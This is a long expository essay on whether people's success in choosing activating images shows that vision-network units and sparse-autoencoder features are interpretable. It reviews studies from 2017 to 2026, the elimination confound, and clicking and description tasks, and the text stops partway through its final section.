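# Does choosing the right images show that a network feature is interpretable?

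## What the image-choice test asks and what "interpretable" can mean

A neural network that recognises images has thousands of internal parts, and training determines what each one responds to. Interpretability research tries to find out what the parts respond to and what they contribute to the network's output. The image-choice test is a psychological experiment that measures how well people can do this for one part at a time. Researchers use the scores to compare one part with another, or one network with another.

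In a trial, the participant sees nine images on the right that made one part of the network respond very strongly, and nine on the left that made it respond very weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle, one from each extreme, and the participant has to pick the one that goes with the group on the right.

Suppose the nine images on the right all show birds, and the nine on the left show cars, bowls and keyboards. One new photograph shows a heron and the other a lorry. Almost anyone would correctly match the heron with the birds, but it is less obvious what they would then know about the network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) describes a similar case. The photographs that most strongly activate a part of the network sensitive to feathers would probably show birds, which makes it hard to tell whether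 that part responds to feathers or to beaks, claws, greenery or blue sky. The heron would be the correct choice whichever of these the part responds to.

### Units, features and directions

Most of the networks in these experiments are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position. Researchers treat the filter's output channel as one unit and average its map into a single number, the unit's activation for that image. The unit's feature is whatever in an image raises its activation.

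Researchers usually show a person what a unit responds to in one of two ways. One is to show exemplars, which are natural photographs from the very top or bottom of the unit's activation ranking. The other is feature visualisation, in which a program creates a synthetic image by starting from random noise and changing the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Researchers hoped that such an image would contain only what drives the unit, such as feathers without the rest of the bird.

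Many units do not correspond to a single feature. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cars and cats. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic.

A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network encodes more features than it has units. In a layer with *d* units, the activations for one image form a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a feature can be a direction in that space instead of a single unit. Only *d* directions can be perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. If the network encodes *m* features this way, with *m* much larger than *d*, each unit helps represent several of them. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress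 that this remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic units also occur where the features do not outnumber the units.

Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for looking past single units. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations *h* as a sum of a few directions out of a long list. In the standard form, training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The columns of *D* are the directions, and *z* holds the amount of each one in a given input. The first term penalizes inaccurate rewriting. The second pushes most entries of *z* to zero, and λ sets the strength of this effect. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders of a related type on vision models. For most of the models, the autoencoder replaced 768 dimensions with 7,680 directions, at most 38 of which could be active for any one image patch.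 If the method works, each direction stands for one thing, and researchers can test people on directions just as they do on units.

### How the test runs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They ran it in a laboratory with 33 people and one network, GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues later moved it online and extended it to nine networks, using much the same procedure.

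Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 randomly drawn units from each network, picking a layer first and then a unit within that layer. Drawing from all units at once would have favoured the later layers, because convolutional networks usually have more units there. They left out the first convolutional layer, whose filters a researcher can inspect directly.

Borowski and colleagues then passed the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, through the network and sorted them by the unit's activation. Reference and query images both come from the two ends of this list. The online version used photographs from ImageNet's training set, with twenty trials prepared per unit. At the strong end, the top 180 photographs were the reference images and the next twenty were the query images. Each trial used one reference photograph from each of nine rank bands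 within the 180, so that no trial had an unusually strong or weak set of references. The same procedure applied to the weak end. In the synthetic version of the task, feature visualisations replace the reference photographs, while the query images stay natural.

Both teams deliberately made the task as easy as possible by taking the query images from the extremes of a unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues wanted an upper bound on how much the reference images could help, and they warned that their results might not carry over to query images with less extreme activations. A score on the standard test therefore applies only to those extremes.

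Participants need very little background. In the laboratory, the experimenter told lay participants that the strong images were the "favorite images" of a "computer program" and asked which query image would be another favourite. The online instructions deliberately did not tell people to look for colours or shapes. Each online participant had to solve at least five practice trials before the 40 real ones. Participants also rated their confidence on a three-point scale and saw after every answer whether they had been right.

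Catch trials check that people are paying attention. In the laboratory version, one query image was a copy of one of the reference images, so the answer was obvious. The online version mixed five obvious trials in with the 40 real ones. It excluded anyone who failed more than one of the five, finished in under 135 seconds, or chose the same screen position more than 90% of the time. Of some 133,000 responses, 76,000 passed all the checks.

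A unit's interpretability score is the share of its trials that participants answered correctly, and a network's score is the average over its units. For each network and type of reference image, 63 accepted participants answered 40 trials each, giving 2,520 answers, or 30 for each of the 84 units. Someone guessing between the two options is right half the time, so the scale in practice runs from 0.5 to 1.

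If participants know the answer on a fraction *k* of trials and guess on the rest, their expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so a score of 0.80 means that they knew the answer on only 60% of trials. The score for any single unit is also imprecise. If the 30 answers are independent, a measured 0.80 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and pure guessing produces 20 or more correct answers about one time in twenty. Averages over 84 units are much more precise, which is one reason to trust comparisons between networks more than a judgment about one unit.

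### The earlier approach: matching units to labels

Before anyone ran this test, the best-known way to score units was *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which defined interpretability as alignment with a set of concepts that people had already labelled. The team assembled a dataset called Broden, in which human annotators had marked objects, parts and materials pixel by pixel and labelled scenes and textures for whole images. The team generated the colour labels itself by giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names.

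The method measures how well each unit outlines a concept. The program finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions and marks the regions above that level. It then compares those regions with the annotators' outlines of a concept such as "dog". The unit's score for that concept is the total area where the two overlap across the dataset, divided by the total area that either covers. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if this score exceeds 0.04, and it is labeled with its highest-scoring concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has a detector.

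A threshold of 4% is lenient, but *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that only a small fraction of units passed it, even in the study's most "interpretable" network. Only about a quarter of the concepts had a matching unit.

Some of the shortfall comes from the dictionary rather than the network. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept is to a person. They took units for which people had already agreed on a description and asked raters whether the automatic label fitted the unit's strongest image patches. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the descriptions people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, respectively. Early layers respond to small patterns of colour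 and texture, and Broden had too few labels for them.

Testing people avoids the need for a fixed vocabulary of concepts, which Colin and colleagues list among the main limits of Network Dissection. A participant can match one odd texture to another without having a name for it. Borowski and colleagues gave a different reason for their experiment. They wanted to know whether feature visualisations, which many researchers relied on and others distrusted, gave people useful information about a network. They included natural photographs only as a baseline, but participants did better with the photographs, answering correctly 92% of the time, against 82% with the visualisations.

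Network Dissection labels each unit with a word, which may be wrong but which anyone can dispute. That check is lost in the image-choice test, which gives each unit only a number. A unit can score 0.95 even if no participant or researcher has written down what it responds to.

### Three claims behind one word

So "this feature is interpretable" can mean at least three things, and the bird photographs show how far apart they are.

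"Interpretable" can mean that a person can predict when the feature fires. Someone who picks the right image has made one such prediction correctly. For explanations in general, Barez and colleagues propose measuring how often people predict correctly with the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. The subtraction accounts for what people could have guessed anyway, and Borowski and colleagues included a condition with no reference images for the same purpose. Klindt and colleagues go further and adopt human judgement in such experiments as their working definition of interpretability, arguing that strict definitions of everyday concepts tend to fail.

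"Interpretable" can also mean that a person can say what the feature responds to. In this sense, "birds" and "feathers" are different answers, and at most one is accurate. Colin and colleagues test this by asking participants for a short written description, then checking whether it fits the images that activate the feature most strongly and whether different participants write similar descriptions. They use a separate task in which people click where they expect the feature to fire in a new image. They think a feature can be easy to locate but hard to describe, or the reverse.

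The most demanding meaning of "interpretable" is that a person knows which factor the feature encodes and what the network does with it. A factor is something that can vary on its own in the process that produced the images, such as shape, colour or pose. Feathers and blue sky often occur together in photographs, but they are separate factors, and a picture of a feather on a kitchen table shows one without the other. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) bases its account of interpretability on this idea. It assumes that the true factors are easier to interpret than mixtures of them, so a neuron selective for elephants should score higher than one that responds to elephants and balls.

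Knowing which factor a unit tracks doesn't tell us how the network uses it. A unit may reliably track feathers while the network's decision that an image shows a bird depends on something else. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. One of their measures is necessity, the share of the network's performance on a task that is lost when researchers replace a part's activations with neutral values. If accuracy on birds fell from 90% to 60%, the part's necessity for that task would be one third. Choosing between two photographs involves no such intervention. Neither does Network Dissection, as *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* points out.

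A feature can be interpretable in one of these senses but not in another. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may consistently use concepts that have no natural description in human language. A researcher might establish the causal role of such a feature by experiment and still be unable to say what it represents. Conversely, everyone might agree that a unit responds to "bird", and that description might predict very well which images activate it most strongly, even though the unit actually responds to feathers.

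The image-choice test measures how well people can predict a unit's response to images at the two ends of its range. Papers that report its results call the number an interpretability score. That name could equally mean that people can predict the feature, that they can describe it, or that they know what it encodes and what it does. It is an open question which of these a high score supports.

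## The view that correct prediction is what interpretability means

The image-choice test directly measures only one of these three senses, prediction. A cautious researcher could treat a good score as a hint that the feature is also interpretable in the other two senses. Some researchers go further and hold that a system is interpretable to the extent that people can predict what it will do, and that someone who can predict it already understands it.

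### Pictures that cannot be wrong

Researchers have often decided what a neuron does by looking at images that activate it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that this is weak evidence, because a vivid picture can make people strongly feel they understand the network whether or not it represents the network accurately. They warned that visual inspection can work like a Rorschach test, in which people's descriptions of an inkblot reveal more about themselves than about the ink.

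Suppose a researcher looks at a feature visualisation and decides that the unit detects fur. If the image had shown wheels, the researcher would have decided that the unit detects wheels. The researcher would call the unit interpretable either way, so this procedure doesn't test whether it is.

Leavitt and Morcos's main example is the saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that mattered most to a network's decision, such as a cat's ears when the network answers "cat". In one experiment they review, many saliency methods produced nearly identical maps after the experimenters had reset all the network's parameters. A plain edge detector, which has no access to the network, often produced similar pictures. People's eyes go to edges, so a map that traces edges will look like a sensible explanation of almost any network. Other researchers gave people saliency maps and asked them to predict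 a network's answers. The maps helped a little in one study and not at all in another.

Images of what most activates a single neuron can mislead in the same way. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example of a neuron that responds to random television static. A program that searches for the input that most activates this neuron may return a plain grey square, and nobody who saw only the square would expect the neuron to respond to static.

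They recommended that researchers state hypotheses that could turn out false, replace inspection with measurement, and run controlled experiments with people whenever a method is meant to inform people. The image-choice test fits this advice well. Anyone who says a unit is interpretable predicts that participants will choose correctly more than 50% of the time, and that prediction could turn out false.

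Leavitt and Morcos wanted more than this, however. In their view, the stronger hypotheses are about causes, for example that a particular change to a representation will cause a particular change in the output. They also doubted that single neurons were the right thing to study. In earlier work, they had trained networks to have neurons less selective for particular classes of image, and the networks worked about as well as before or better. Their argument supports using a test that can fail, but it doesn't show that predicting activations is the only test a feature has to pass.

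### From a useful test to a definition

Colin, Fel and colleagues took that further step in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). They started from the linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Most people in the field regard it as interpretable. They suggested that this is because a person can grasp the rule and work out the output for any input. On their account, a model "is interpretable because the output can be predicted".

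They called the person a "meta-predictor", someone who predicts the predictor, and built an experiment around the idea. Participants study *K* images together with the model's answers. One group also sees an explanation of each answer, and another group does not. Everyone then has to predict the model's answers to new images, with no explanations on show. The value of the explanations is

Utility-*K* = P(correct prediction after training with explanations) / P(correct prediction after training without them)

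If people reach 75% accuracy with the explanations and 60% without, the utility is 75/60, or 1.25. Hiding the explanations during the test matters because a heatmap of the new image might reveal the answer without helping anyone understand how the model works. How much participants like an explanation doesn't matter, since that doesn't make them better at predicting.

The 1,150 participants predicted the decisions of whole networks, with heatmaps as the explanations, so the numbers do not apply to single units. They do show that a prediction test can reveal when a popular explanation method doesn't help people. One network told huskies from wolves by the background instead of the animal. After three rounds of training, participants who had seen heatmaps from the most useful method predicted the network's answers 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. On a harder problem,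 telling kit foxes from red foxes, none of the six heatmap methods helped. The usual automated measure of a heatmap's faithfulness to the network did not predict which methods would help people.

Klindt and colleagues reached a similar position from the philosophy of language. A strict definition of "interpretable" would list conditions that every interpretable feature meets and nothing else does. They point out that philosophers have failed to find such lists for many ordinary categories, and they cite Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose best-known example was the word "game". Chess, football and patience share no property that sets them apart from everything else, yet people use the word without trouble. Klindt and colleagues therefore take what they call a "pragmatic view" and measure human judgement to determine whether a representation is interpretable. They likewise define "feature" by what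 people can discern in psychophysics experiments, which measure how people perceive images and other stimuli.

Defining interpretability as correct prediction is a reasonable way to get research started, and other sciences have also begun measuring things before they could define them. But this definition is in tension with the argument from falsifiability. Although a claim about a particular unit can still fail, no result could show that the test measures the wrong thing. Researchers can discover that the test is poor evidence of interpretability only if they treat it as evidence rather than as the definition.

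The argument also supports a different experiment from the one researchers ran. Wittgenstein's point would justify asking competent people whether a unit is interpretable, much as one might ask them whether chess is a game. In the image-choice test, participants pick a photograph instead, and the researchers infer interpretability from how often they pick correctly. The first experiments of this kind collected some evidence on whether performance and opinion are correlated.

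### What Borowski and colleagues found

Borowski and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, ten people who knew convolutional networks worked through 45 units of GoogLeNet. They chose the right image 92% of the time with natural photographs as references and 82% of the time with feature visualisations. With no reference images, they were close to chance. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with visualisations when they were right, and were more confident.

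The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and 80 units. It varied how many images people saw:

| Reference images shown | Natural photographs | Feature visualisations |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | about 65% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

Photographs did better than feature visualisations in every arrangement, and extra images helped more when they were photographs. This counted against feature visualisation, which its supporters had expected to be more precise than photographs.

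The experts did no better than the lay participants, which Borowski and colleagues had not expected. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest advantage, but the result made it reasonable to move the test online and recruit the general public. It also fits the view that understanding a unit means being able to predict it, since on that view someone who has never heard of a convolutional network can understand a unit as well as a specialist can.

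Borowski and colleagues also worried that published visualisations might show unusually interpretable units, because their creators choose which ones to include. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were picked for looking interpretable. People did only slightly better on these than on randomly drawn units.

Participants' opinions of the visualisations did not match how well they performed with them. They rated how intuitive they found the visualisations as an explanation of the photographs, on a slider from −100 to +100. The ratings were scattered widely around a neutral average, although all three units they rated came from the hand-picked, supposedly clear ones. Yet people using visualisations were right far more often than chance. Anyone who defines interpretability by human judgement has to decide whether to rely on people's opinions or their performance, and researchers who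 use the image-choice test have chosen performance.

The units that participants found easy tended to respond to clear object parts or shapes. For the hard ones, the reference images were often too varied, or had something in common that matched no familiar concept. On one unit, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with visualisations, but nine did with photographs. On another, it was the other way round. Ten answers per unit is very little data, but the pattern suggests that the same unit can look interpretable or not depending on the kind of images used to show it.

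That was not a problem for Borowski and colleagues, because they were evaluating the pictures. They described their task as "only one specific way" to measure how informative an explanation is, and said it did not establish how useful the same explanations would be for other purposes.

### Nine networks and no gain from scale

Zimmermann and colleagues kept the task but used it to evaluate units and networks instead of pictures. They cite Leavitt and Morcos as a reason to test falsifiable hypotheses, and they tested the hypothesis that larger networks and larger training sets make units easier to interpret.

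It was reasonable to expect larger networks, and those trained on more data, to be more interpretable. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people would recognise. A larger network also has more units, so there is less need for each one to represent several features. The nine networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a ConvNeXt model with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million labelled images and others on 400 million images with captions. One was trained to withstand adversarial changes, tiny alterations to an image that fool a network.

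The researchers decided that a ten-percentage-point difference between two networks would matter in practice, and used a pilot study to work out how many units they needed to detect it. The data they released cover 767 units. About a fifth of the responses they rejected failed the quality checks only because the worker had taken part before.

With natural photographs, every network scored about 80%. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and none of the newer networks beat GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. The ConvNeXt model and the vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a grid of patches, scored somewhat lower. The networks' accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs ranged from about 60% to 85%, but the more accurate networks were no easier to interpret, and neither were those whose decisions were more like people's.

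Feature visualisations did worse than photographs for every network the team tested them on. The team left out the vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make visualisations for them. Adversarial training made the visualisations noticeably more helpful, as earlier researchers had hoped, but photographs were still far better.

Interpretability varied much more between units within a single network than between networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not find out why. They checked whether units are easier to interpret if they respond to only a few images or if their response is concentrated in one part of the image, but neither property was a useful guide. A unit's depth had a clear effect only in the two models trained on captioned images, where later layers scored better than early ones.

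This result is probably the best example in favor of the prediction view. A plausible hypothesis failed a test that it could have passed. Researchers who had only looked at the images could have argued about the hypothesis indefinitely.

The paper's claims are narrower than its title might suggest. Zimmermann and colleagues say that they measure "one form" of mechanistic interpretability and that the field has no agreed standard for measuring it. They explicitly assume that each feature lies along a single unit instead of being spread across many. They think the above-chance scores show that this approach isn't entirely misguided, but accept that the scores don't rule out other kinds of encoding. They concede that better explanations of units might reveal interpretability that photographs and visualisations miss. When they made the task harder by choosing less extreme query images, scores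 fell sharply, and they concluded that people's understanding of a unit's overall behaviour is quite limited.

Their main defence of the test is that it closely mirrors what researchers do in practice. That seems fair, since a researcher who wants to know what a unit does will usually look at the images that activate it most and try to find what they have in common, as participants do. But this only shows that participants are in the same position as researchers. If looking at those images is a poor way to find out what a unit does, the test has the same weakness.

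### What later researchers kept

The method comes from these two studies. Later researchers have reused pieces of it, partly because the full method is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000, and GoogLeNet is a small network.

Klindt and colleagues kept the two-option choice but replaced the participant with a program that picks whichever query image is more similar to the reference images. Its results agreed moderately well with people's on the early layers of one network and less well on later ones. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed a method that can score far more units than any experiment with people could, and they report that its scores correlate well with the human scores. Both teams used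 human answers as the standard for their automated methods.

In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues kept the human participants and the nine strongly activating photographs, but tested directions from sparse autoencoders instead of single units. They concluded from a control experiment that people can get the two-option choice right by elimination, so they replaced it with two other tasks. One of these, the clicking task, still tests prediction. On this task, where chance is 50, a standard vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 86, and four newer general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 71 and 80. A model's capability did not predict its score. The main finding of 2023, that better networks are not easier to interpret, therefore also held with different models and a different task.

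Julien Colin and Thomas Serre worked on both this study and the 2022 study that equated interpretability with prediction. By 2026, they and their co-authors were also asking people to describe each feature in words. Participants were more confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features than in those of any other model's, yet they agreed with one another least about them, which suggests why the researchers might have wanted more than people's impressions.

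Prediction is still a standard measure, but no longer the only one. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists it alongside two other tests of whether an explanation helps people. One measures how much more often people manage to fix a model's errors when they have the explanation. The other measures how much different people agree on what the explanation means, after correcting for chance agreement.

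### If prediction is all there is

A researcher who uses the image-choice test as one measure among several can treat a high score as a good sign and look for more evidence, but one who thinks interpretability just means correct prediction has to accept some odd conclusions.

Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants only which set of reference images a query image fitted better. A participant could therefore score 100% on a unit without knowing that the unit, or the network, existed. On the prediction view, this person understands the unit perfectly. Borowski and colleagues admitted that they were "often surprised" when participants chose correctly, and that they could not tell why. On the prediction view, the researchers still had to explain how the participants chose, but nothing more about the unit.

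Suppose two people have studied the same nine photographs of birds. One thinks the unit responds to feathers, and the other thinks it responds to beaks. Both get 19 out of 20 trials right, because nearly every bird photograph that shows feathers also shows a beak. If understanding is correct prediction, they understand the unit equally well, even though at least one of them is wrong about what it responds to.

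A defender of the view could reply that the two people should be shown more images, such as a pillow leaking feathers or a close-up of a beak, for which their predictions would differ. Colin, Fel and colleagues can make this reply easily, since their linear classifier was interpretable because people could predict its output for *any* input. The reply is harder to make for someone who relies on the standard image-choice score, which comes from a small set of photographs at the two extremes. It also makes a person's understanding depend on which images the experimenter thought to include. Until the two people are shown an image like the pillow, the prediction view gives no reason to say that either understands the unit better than the other.

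## The view that people can choose correctly without grasping the feature

On some trials, a participant can choose correctly without any theory of what the unit responds to, unlike the two people who disagreed about feathers and beaks. The nine weakly activating reference images can be enough, because one of the two query images is always weakly activating too. A participant who can spot that image can pick the other one.

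Colin and colleagues (2026) give the example of a trial in which the weak images make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, but it is hard to say what the nine strong images have in common. A participant who sees that one query image belongs with the corn will choose the other. That answer raises the unit's interpretability score, although the participant has learned only that the unit does not respond to corn.

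### Selecting and rejecting

A few people in the first laboratory experiment had already told Borowski and colleagues that they sometimes chose by exclusion, which was trivial when they could easily identify the weak query image. These comments prompted a comparison of trials with and without weak reference images in the second experiment, and accuracy tended to be higher when weak images were shown. Borowski and colleagues wanted an upper bound on accuracy, so they treated this as a benefit of showing weak images. Colin and colleagues consider it a flaw, because a higher score may no longer mean a better understanding of the unit.

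Psychologists who train animals have the same problem. An animal that reliably picks a red disc over a green one may have learned to choose red or to avoid green, and its success rate would be the same either way. Wolff, Galizio and Bruce (2024), in *This or not that*, call these select control and reject control. They separated the two in four rats that removed scented lids from cups to find food. One scent always covered food and another never did. A third scent, the "blank", covered food only when paired with the scent that never did. A rat that picks the blank in that pairing is presumably rejecting the other scent, because the blank alone doesn't indicate whether there is food.

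The researchers then added the blank to a memory task in which the right lid was the one whose scent was new in that session. The rats had been using both strategies, since they did about as well as usual when they had to select the right scent and better than chance when they could only reject the wrong one.

The same design would work for images. An experimenter could replace one query image at a time with a photograph from the middle of the unit's activation range. If participants did well when the strong image remained but badly when the weak one remained, they would be selecting the strong image. The opposite result would mean that they were rejecting the weak one.

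### The test without the strong images

Colin and colleagues removed information from the reference images. They reran trials for two of the networks that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. They kept the usual weak images but replaced the strong ones with images from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which give almost no information about what the unit responds to. If the test measured only how well people understand the feature, participants should have scored 50%.

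People did better than chance on both networks. For ResNet-50, 62 people answered 2,480 trials and got 60.0% right (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 people answered 1,840 trials and got 53.6% right (51.3% to 55.9%). The weak images are the likely reason, since Borowski and colleagues had found that people scored close to chance without reference images.

If people either know the answer or guess, a score of 60.0% means that they knew it on 20% of trials. For ViT-B/32, the figure is about 7%. These are rough estimates of how often elimination works. Participants may have relied on the weak reference images more than they normally would because the others were no use, which would make the estimates too high. But a photograph of corn may stand out more against nine strong images without corn than against nine arbitrary ones, which would make them too low.

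Even so, 60% is far below the 83% that people scored on ResNet-50 in the ordinary test. By the same reasoning, people who scored 83% knew the answer on 66% of trials, so elimination alone could explain less than a third of those trials. For ViT-B/32, it could explain about an eighth. The strong images therefore provided most of the useful information, and the control does not show that the test is worthless.

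### Whether the ranking of the networks reverses

Colin and colleagues also argue that, although ResNet-50 scored higher than ViT-B/32 on the standard test, the order reverses once each score is compared with its own baseline. The last row of this table shows a different correction, which their paper does not include.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 83% | 80% |
| Baseline, without informative strong images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
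| Gain over the baseline | 23 points | about 26 points (27 in the paper) |
| Gain as a share of the room above the baseline | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Subtracting the baseline from each score favours the network with the lower baseline. ResNet-50 can gain at most 40 points over its baseline, while ViT-B/32 can gain more than 46. Dividing each network's gain by its largest possible gain removes this advantage, and the two results are then almost equal.

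Suppose people can answer 20% of the ResNet-50 trials by elimination, as the control suggests, and could answer the same trials that way in the ordinary test. They knew the answer on 66 of every 100 trials in total, so they must have known it on 46 of the 80 they couldn't answer by elimination. The division gives this share, 57.5%.

Even the subtraction is only weak evidence that the ranking reversed. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) explains that the 83% was read from a graph. That figure has a margin of error of two points. If the transformer's score is equally precise, the two gains differ by about 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about four. The two networks were also only three points apart, well below the ten-point threshold that Zimmermann and colleagues had set, so there was little ranking to reverse.

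The baselines differ by more than six points, twice the gap between the raw scores. Anyone who ranks networks by small differences on the standard test could therefore be ranking them by how easy their weak images are to rule out. The evidence supports this warning, but it does not show that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable network. With the second correction, the networks hardly differ, as Zimmermann and colleagues had already reported.

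### When the weak images match the strong ones

The 2024 experiments studied elimination another way, by leaving the strong images in place and making the weak ones harder to dismiss. They began with a trial much like the corn example, in which a participant could easily tell that a unit was not a monkey detector but would have struggled to say what it did detect. The researchers called this a semantic confound, meaning that people can sort the images by the kind of thing they show. For instance, a unit that responds to fish scales may have fish among its strong images and dogs among its weak ones, so a participant can match fish with fish without thinking about scales.

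To reduce the problem, they looked up the ImageNet categories of the strong reference images and searched the 400 weakest images for nine from the same categories. If they found too few, they searched broader categories. Ideally, a unit with fish among its strong images would also have fish among its weak ones.

The study mainly aimed to compare single units with learned directions. To learn the directions, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates a table of activations as a product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. For each of 80 units in a network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the activations of the unit's layer. They tested people on the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten. They recruited 481 people for three experiments, the last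 using VGG16, an older convolutional network.

| Network and weak reference images | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched by category | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched by category | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Matching the categories hardly changed the scores. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on single units and rose slightly on directions. Colin and colleagues suspected that the matching had only partly worked, because some trials still seemed solvable by category when they looked through them.

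Another possible explanation is that people may often recognise what the strong images have in common on the same trials they could have solved by elimination, so removing elimination would reduce their accuracy only slightly. This would also reconcile the result with the 60% in the later control, which measured how well people do with elimination alone, not how many correct answers depend on it.

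The advantage of directions over units also grew, from 4.7 points to 8.9, when the researchers made elimination harder. If people did better on directions only because the weak images were easier to dismiss, the advantage should have shrunk. More likely, the strong images for a direction have more in common than those for a unit. The researchers checked that the advantage did not come from picking directions that the network's output doesn't depend on. On ResNet-50, the output was about as sensitive to the directions as to the units, and on VGG16 it was slightly more sensitive to the directions.

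The choice between units and directions also affects how networks compare. ResNet-50 and VGG16 did not differ significantly on single units, but ResNet-50 was 3.6 points ahead on directions. Its directions were spread over more units, which fits the idea that each of its units represents more features. A comparison based on single units could therefore miss a real difference between networks even if nobody used elimination.

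### Knowing what a unit does not respond to

Choosing by elimination may still involve understanding, since someone who knows that corn produces a very low activation knows something true about the unit. Wolff and colleagues describe rejection as the basis of learning by exclusion, which people use to acquire language. Borowski and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that negative examples help people understand a set of data. If interpretability is whatever experiments on human judgement measure, as Klindt and colleagues propose, there is no clear reason to accept judgements based on the nine strong images and discount those based on the nine weak ones.

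However, how much a person has learned depends on what they have ruled out. "Not corn" is true of almost every unit in the network, so a person who knows only this about a unit could not tell it from thousands of others, and would have to guess if neither query image showed corn. The knowledge helps in the test because the experimenter takes the weak query image from the same end of the ranking as the weak reference images. Outside the test, a researcher who wants to know what a unit contributes will rarely have such a pair of images.

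Elimination is only one way to choose correctly without grasping the feature. A participant who matches fish with fish is using the strong images, so this strategy raises the score but not the baseline in the 2026 control, and subtracting the baseline does not remove its effect.

### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues instead used clicking and description tasks, which have no wrong option to rule out. In both, participants see nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, a heatmap for each showing where the feature fires, and a synthetic feature visualisation, but no weakly activating images. They then either click on a new photograph or write a description and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

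The researchers score each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. They make the heatmaps with a method called RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Let *p* be the share of pixels that are no hotter than the one the participant clicked, and let *m* be the same share for a pixel of average heat. The score is

*s* = 0.5 × *p*/*m*, if *p* is less than *m*

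*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), otherwise

A click scores 0.5 if it lands on a pixel of average heat and 1 if it lands on the hottest pixel. Suppose a feature fires in one small area, so that 80% of the pixels are cooler than average. A click at the 95th percentile of heat then scores 0.875, and one at the 40th percentile scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues call a score of 0.5 "chance" and report the scores out of 100.

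The researchers score the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fits the images. To measure it, they crop each strong photograph to the area where the feature fires most, then use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to rate how similar the crops are to the description. Descriptions of the wrong feature average about 0.19. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured with a language model that compares sentences.

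The study covered six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled images, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. The table shows the median scores for the two tasks and the average confidence.

| Model | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
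| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beat the four newer models on plausibility and agreement as well as clicking. People were most confident with DINOv2, but it came last on both clicking and agreement. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is. The confidence ratings span only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so DINOv2 did not feel much clearer than the others, but people's confidence did not indicate how badly they would do.

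Models whose features fire in small areas of the image did better on both tasks, perhaps because people then have something definite to point at and name. This concentration was the best predictor of a model's scores, but the correlations, though strong, are tentative because there were only six models.

### What the new scores leave open

Clicking on pixels at random gives an expected score of 0.75 − *m*/2, which equals the 0.5 for a click at average heat only when half the pixels are cooler than average. For the concentrated feature in the example above, random clicking would score 0.35.

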